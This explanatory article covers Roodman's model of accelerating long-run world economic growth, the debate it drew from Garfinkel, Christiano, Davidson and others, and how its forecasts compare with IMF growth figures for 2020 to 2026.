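The third is energy and natural resources. Roodman followed the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, who stressed that all production depends on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. His illustrative economy holds resources constant, which slows growth but does not prevent an explosion. He therefore reran the simulation with a stock of resources that production depletes and that renews itself by 0.1% a year.

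At first the stock grows, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier than before. But as output soars, it consumes resources much faster than they can recover, so the stock plunges and output falls to zero with it.

Roodman hoped that the scenario was unrealistic. People in the simulation keep depleting resources at the same rate per unit of output until nothing is left, whereas real people might switch to cleaner energy or repair the damage. Current scarcity doesn't suggest an imminent collapse either. Trammell and Korinek note that the earth receives energy from sunlight more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses energy, although they expect resources to limit growth eventually if technology cannot stretch them further. The simulation does show that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting infinite output, so the infinities in simpler models are not enough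 reason to reject every model of accelerating growth.

Roodman concluded that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, very large but finite, and that AI is its most plausible cause. He noted that computers already perform their basic operations a million times faster than the brain does, and that researchers were getting better at making them work like brains. But he said he did not know whether most technological progress lay in the past or the future.

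Roodman concluded more generally that the human system tends to diverge, upward or downward, instead of settling into steady growth. Output might surge, collapse through environmental damage or an AI disaster, or do some of each. This conclusion depends on the same assumption about population as the forecast. In a semi-endogenous economy without labour-replacing AI, growth can slow as the population levels off. Roodman doubted that such a stable model could be realistic over the long run, and thought the range of credible futures was wide.

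## Criticism, replies and the record since 2020

### One accelerating curve or several episodes

In September 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He had written nearly all of the paper before Roodman's post came out, and was mainly responding to Kremer. Roodman had mostly tested acceleration against a constant growth rate throughout history, which is easy to reject. Garfinkel instead tested it against a "phase transition", in which the economy went from slow to fast growth once some barrier was overcome around the industrial revolution.

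Garfinkel considered the premodern data too poor to decide between the two. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also modeled the population growth rate as proportional to a power of population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one observation at a time. The exponent, which corresponds to B, was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer intervals more weight made the exponent significantly positive for most of the period, but only because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

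Adding the industrial revolution to the data doesn't settle which account is right. Garfinkel pointed out that the exponent B would also be positive for a history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Both accounts therefore predict a positive B in a series that runs to the present, such as Roodman's.

Garfinkel leaned towards a phase transition, mostly because of arguments from economic historians. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, similarly advanced and with some thirty times the population, made little technical progress in the same period. If more people meant more inventions, China should have had the advantage. Barriers other than a small population can also hold growth back for decades. South Korea, for example, has at times grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea. Before fossil fuels, nearly all energy came from plants used as food,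 fodder or firewood, so the supply of land limited how much energy each person could use.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the smoother picture in the comments. He accepted that the population estimates for 1 to 1500 CE were probably too noisy to use, but thought that even without them, continuous acceleration with randomness was the better starting assumption. A model with separate exponential rates for foraging, farming and industry has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth kept rising for centuries instead of jumping to a new constant rate.

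Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years could produce the same gradual rise. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas had increased population in Europe and China after 1500, and that this one-off increase obscures the underlying trend.

Christiano's best quantitative argument for earlier acceleration extrapolates a later growth rate back in time. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, whereas Roodman's series shows 42-fold growth. Growth must then have sped up well before industrialization. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much harder to rule out. Roodman's own margin of error for 1 CE is 75%, so the population in that year isn't known well enough to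 support the argument.

Christiano also thought that random variation of about 500 years was normal on this timescale, and that China might have industrialised a few centuries after Europe without Europe's example. Garfinkel answered that most economic historians see no sign that China would have done so. By one set of estimates, industry's share of the Chinese economy fell by half between 1600 and 1840.

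Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, argued that each invention raises output by a limited amount as it spreads. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a great deal, and the last gain little. Total growth looks exponential when these boosts come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. An invention's effect also depends on the size of the sector that uses it, so a great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of it came from farming. A fairly smooth GWP curve is therefore compatible with very uneven technical progress.

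Garfinkel called the two accounts at least comparably plausible. Christiano said that history alone supported only a "maybe, maybe not" about future acceleration, but he considered even that a large change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. He did not trust the explosion dates from Roodman's model, because the model treats successive shocks as independent.

### Roodman's reply

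Roodman wrote in the same discussion that he mostly agreed with Christiano. His first objection was that Garfinkel had focused on testing B = 1, although any B above zero leads to an explosion. Evidence against B = 1 therefore counts only against Kremer's exponent. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Garfinkel's interval for B, −0.2 to 0.5, includes zero and stops just short of Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so the population figures before 1700 can barely distinguish steady growth from the acceleration in Roodman's model.

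Roodman also argued that whether a curve fits can be tested only by making assumptions about the errors. Population can be written as any function of time plus an error, y = f(t) + e. If nothing limits the errors, every function fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because e can be whatever difference remains between f and the data. If the errors are assumed, for example, to average zero and be independent of one another, an S-shaped curve that levelled off in 1950 would fail, because every later error would be positive. Of the earlier work Roodman had found, only Kremer's stated and checked such assumptions.

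Roodman's own model fails this kind of check, as the runs of high and low percentiles showed. He had wanted to know whether the apparent episodes could be noise around a simple trend, and within his model they could not. He therefore wrote that episodic acceleration was "quite plausible" and that he would put significant weight on all the episodes being in the past. In his June post he had said only that he did not know whether most technological progress was still to come.

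He did not think the future was safer to predict if growth came in episodes. He noted that after the next of Hanson's growth modes, another could follow within days. Garfinkel largely agreed, and thought that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a reasonable forecaster should give more than a 50% chance to at least one more jump.

Roodman's remaining objection to episodic models was theoretical. In a sum of exponentials, the seeds of every economic revolution must have existed from the beginning, each growing at its own rate until it was large enough to measure. He knew of no simple equation in which the present state of an economy produces the next episode. Garfinkel objected that Kremer's theory seemed to leave out institutions, culture and energy. Roodman answered that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, since they affect how much a society produces from given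 inputs. He added that more people could mean more experiments with them. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate as ideas do.

Roodman ended by discussing the tails of the distribution. If a conventional model gives practically no chance of 30% growth by 2043 and Roodman's gives 50%, a forecaster who assigns 10% weight to Roodman's model should put the chance at 5%. The effect on average future output is more extreme. That average is infinite in the stochastic model, so any positive weight on the model makes the combined average infinite too. This second argument is weaker because it relies on an infinity that Roodman himself considered impossible. If output has any ceiling, a weight of one in a million on the model adds at most a millionth of that ceiling to the average.

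These comments changed how Roodman interpreted his estimates, but the estimates are the same in the May 2026 version of his paper.

### Whether the model can date an AI-driven acceleration

Someone who accepts the accelerating curve can still doubt its dates. Davidson reported that the fitted model first reaches growth of 30% a year at a median date of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Some people had used this date to forecast advanced AI, reasoning that only advanced AI could cause such growth and so must arrive at about the same time.

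Davidson argued against this inference in 2021. His simplest objection was that the model starts from too high a growth rate. Its median forecast for 2020 was 7%, while the most advanced economies were growing at about 2% and the world had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years. The growth rate must double about 1.8 times to go from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. Measured in doublings, the model therefore starts about halfway to explosive growth and omits the slower half.

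The equation shows why this matters so much. Without noise or depreciation, the growth rate r equals s·Y^B, and its own rate of change is B·r². It follows that 1/r falls by B every year, so the time needed to go from growth rate r0 to growth rate r1 is

(1/r0 − 1/r1)/B

With B = 0.552, growth takes about 20 years to rise from 7% to 30% a year. Davidson made the model start from lower growth rates and recalculated the median date, with noise included.

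| Growth in 2020 | Years to reach 30% growth, without noise | Davidson's median date for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (as fitted) | 20 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 85 | about 2110 or later |

He used two methods for the last row. Multiplying the growth rate by 2/7 throughout gave 2110, and a more elaborate adjustment gave 2120 to 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale. He described both as rough and did not claim that they improved the model. Both adjustments overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. Still, he thought the adjusted versions deserved more weight than the original as an outside view, meaning a forecast based only on the statistical record.

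Davidson's other objection applies even to a model with the right starting point. The equation assumes the link from output to population, so it can't be used to predict when AI might restore that link. Growth could also be much faster or slower than the old pattern once the link returned, because people can copy AI systems but not workers, the cost of running an AI system may be unrelated to the cost of feeding a person, and customers may refuse to let AI do some tasks. He concluded that the model was useful for showing that growth could accelerate dramatically, but not very informative otherwise.

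### How others have used the model

In an early response in Vox's Future Perfect newsletter, Dylan Matthews praised Roodman's work more for the questions it opened than for its conclusions. He inferred from it that efforts to influence humanity's long-term course could matter enormously. He also wrote that the trend implied near-infinite growth "over the next few thousand years", a much longer timescale than the model's median date of 2047 suggests.

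In a forum thread about Roodman's post, Jc_Mourrat argued that the rise in growth rates was unsurprising because larger populations innovate more, and that models of early growth normally stop working at some point. On this view, Roodman had improved an estimation method but added nothing to what was known about the future. Nicholas Joseph, in the Alignment Newsletter, noted that steady exponential growth fits the past 70 years quite well and found it unclear which trend should guide a forecast. The newsletter's editor, Rohin Shah, thought explosive growth was plausible, with some limit well short of infinity.

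The model had its largest influence through colleagues at Open Philanthropy. In his June 2021 report, Davidson used it to represent what he called the explosive growth story, which he compared with a standard story based on about 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. The forecasts in an expert survey he cited clearly fit the standard story, averaging 2.1% annual growth in income per person up to 2100. But the experts were shown growth data for the twentieth century only and were not asked about explosive growth. Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible this century. On the dispute about episodes, he thought that the feedback between people and ideas had probably been important, and that structural changes around the industrial revolution had been important too.

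Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, brought the long-run view to a wider audience in 2021 with *Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that present growth is too fast to last. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would multiply by about 10^86, and the galaxy does not contain enough atoms to support that. He therefore expected stagnation, explosion or collapse at some point. This argument relies only on compound growth and a physical limit, so it would still hold if Roodman's model failed.

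Karnofsky used the model as supporting evidence, and in *A note on historical economic growth* he considered what would happen if better data refuted it. He judged the fit of past data to the accelerating pattern "reasonable (though ambiguous)". If history turned out to be a series of distinct growth modes, he would turn to Hanson's extrapolation, which also allows a drastic acceleration this century. Such a finding would weaken his case for AI-driven growth only somewhat, since most of it came from economic theory about what happens when machines replace labour.

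Later economic work has mostly taken that theoretical approach. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds that growth models often predict explosive growth if AI can do most or all tasks. The 2026 papers on automated research also rely on theory, and none of these arguments depends on estimates of world output as far back as 5000 BCE.

Writers still often open the subject with the long record of growth. In a feature quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, *The Economist* begins with growth rising from 0.1% a year before 1700 to 2.8% in the twentieth century, then asks whether AI could make it explode. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, however, are now based on evidence about AI. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites forecasts of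 fully automated AI coders in 2031, from a model, and a strong form of general AI in 2033, from a forecasting site.

### World growth since 2019

The table compares world economic growth from 2020 to 2026 with Roodman's model. Growth rates for 2020 to 2024 come from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are from the IMF's October outlook, as Hou Xintong (2026) reported in *IMF: Global Growth Slows to 3.1%*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The last column applies Roodman's fitted parameters to output at the end of the previous year.

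| Year | Actual world growth (%) | Growth implied by Roodman's fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7 | 7.1 |
| 2021 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 2023 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 2024 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 2026 | 3.1 (projected) | 7.9 |

Growth fell short of the rate implied by the model every year, even during the rebound of 2021. It averaged 3.0% a year from 2020 to 2026, leaving output in 2026 about 23% above its 2019 level, compared with about 69% on the model's median path. The pandemic explains little of the gap. If growth in 2020 and 2021 had matched the 3.4% average of 2022 to 2026, output in 2026 would still be only about 27% above its 2019 level.

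The model's fitted noise is so large that it gives about a one-in-six chance of growth this slow or slower between 2019 and 2026, so the recent shortfall is only weak evidence against it. The stronger evidence is that growth had already been falling short for decades, which independent shocks should not produce.

If the model restarts from output in 2026 with Roodman's parameter estimates unchanged, the implied growth rate rises to 8% despite the slow years, and the median explosion is delayed by only four years, to about 2051. Re-estimating the parameters would probably delay it further, as adding the data for 2000 to 2019 did.

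Davidson's version that starts from 3.5% has done much better. Its noise-free path puts output in 2026 about 30% above the 2019 level. But a constant growth rate of 3.5% would have given 27%, so these seven years cannot show whether growth is accelerating slowly or not at all. The IMF has so far described AI's effect mainly as an investment boom that raises demand, and considers it an open question whether higher productivity will follow.

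Growth over the next few years should make it clearer which forecast is most accurate. For 2031, the IMF projected in April that the world economy would grow 3.1%, while Davidson's 3.5% version implies about 4.4% and Roodman's original parameters, restarted from 2026, imply about 10%.
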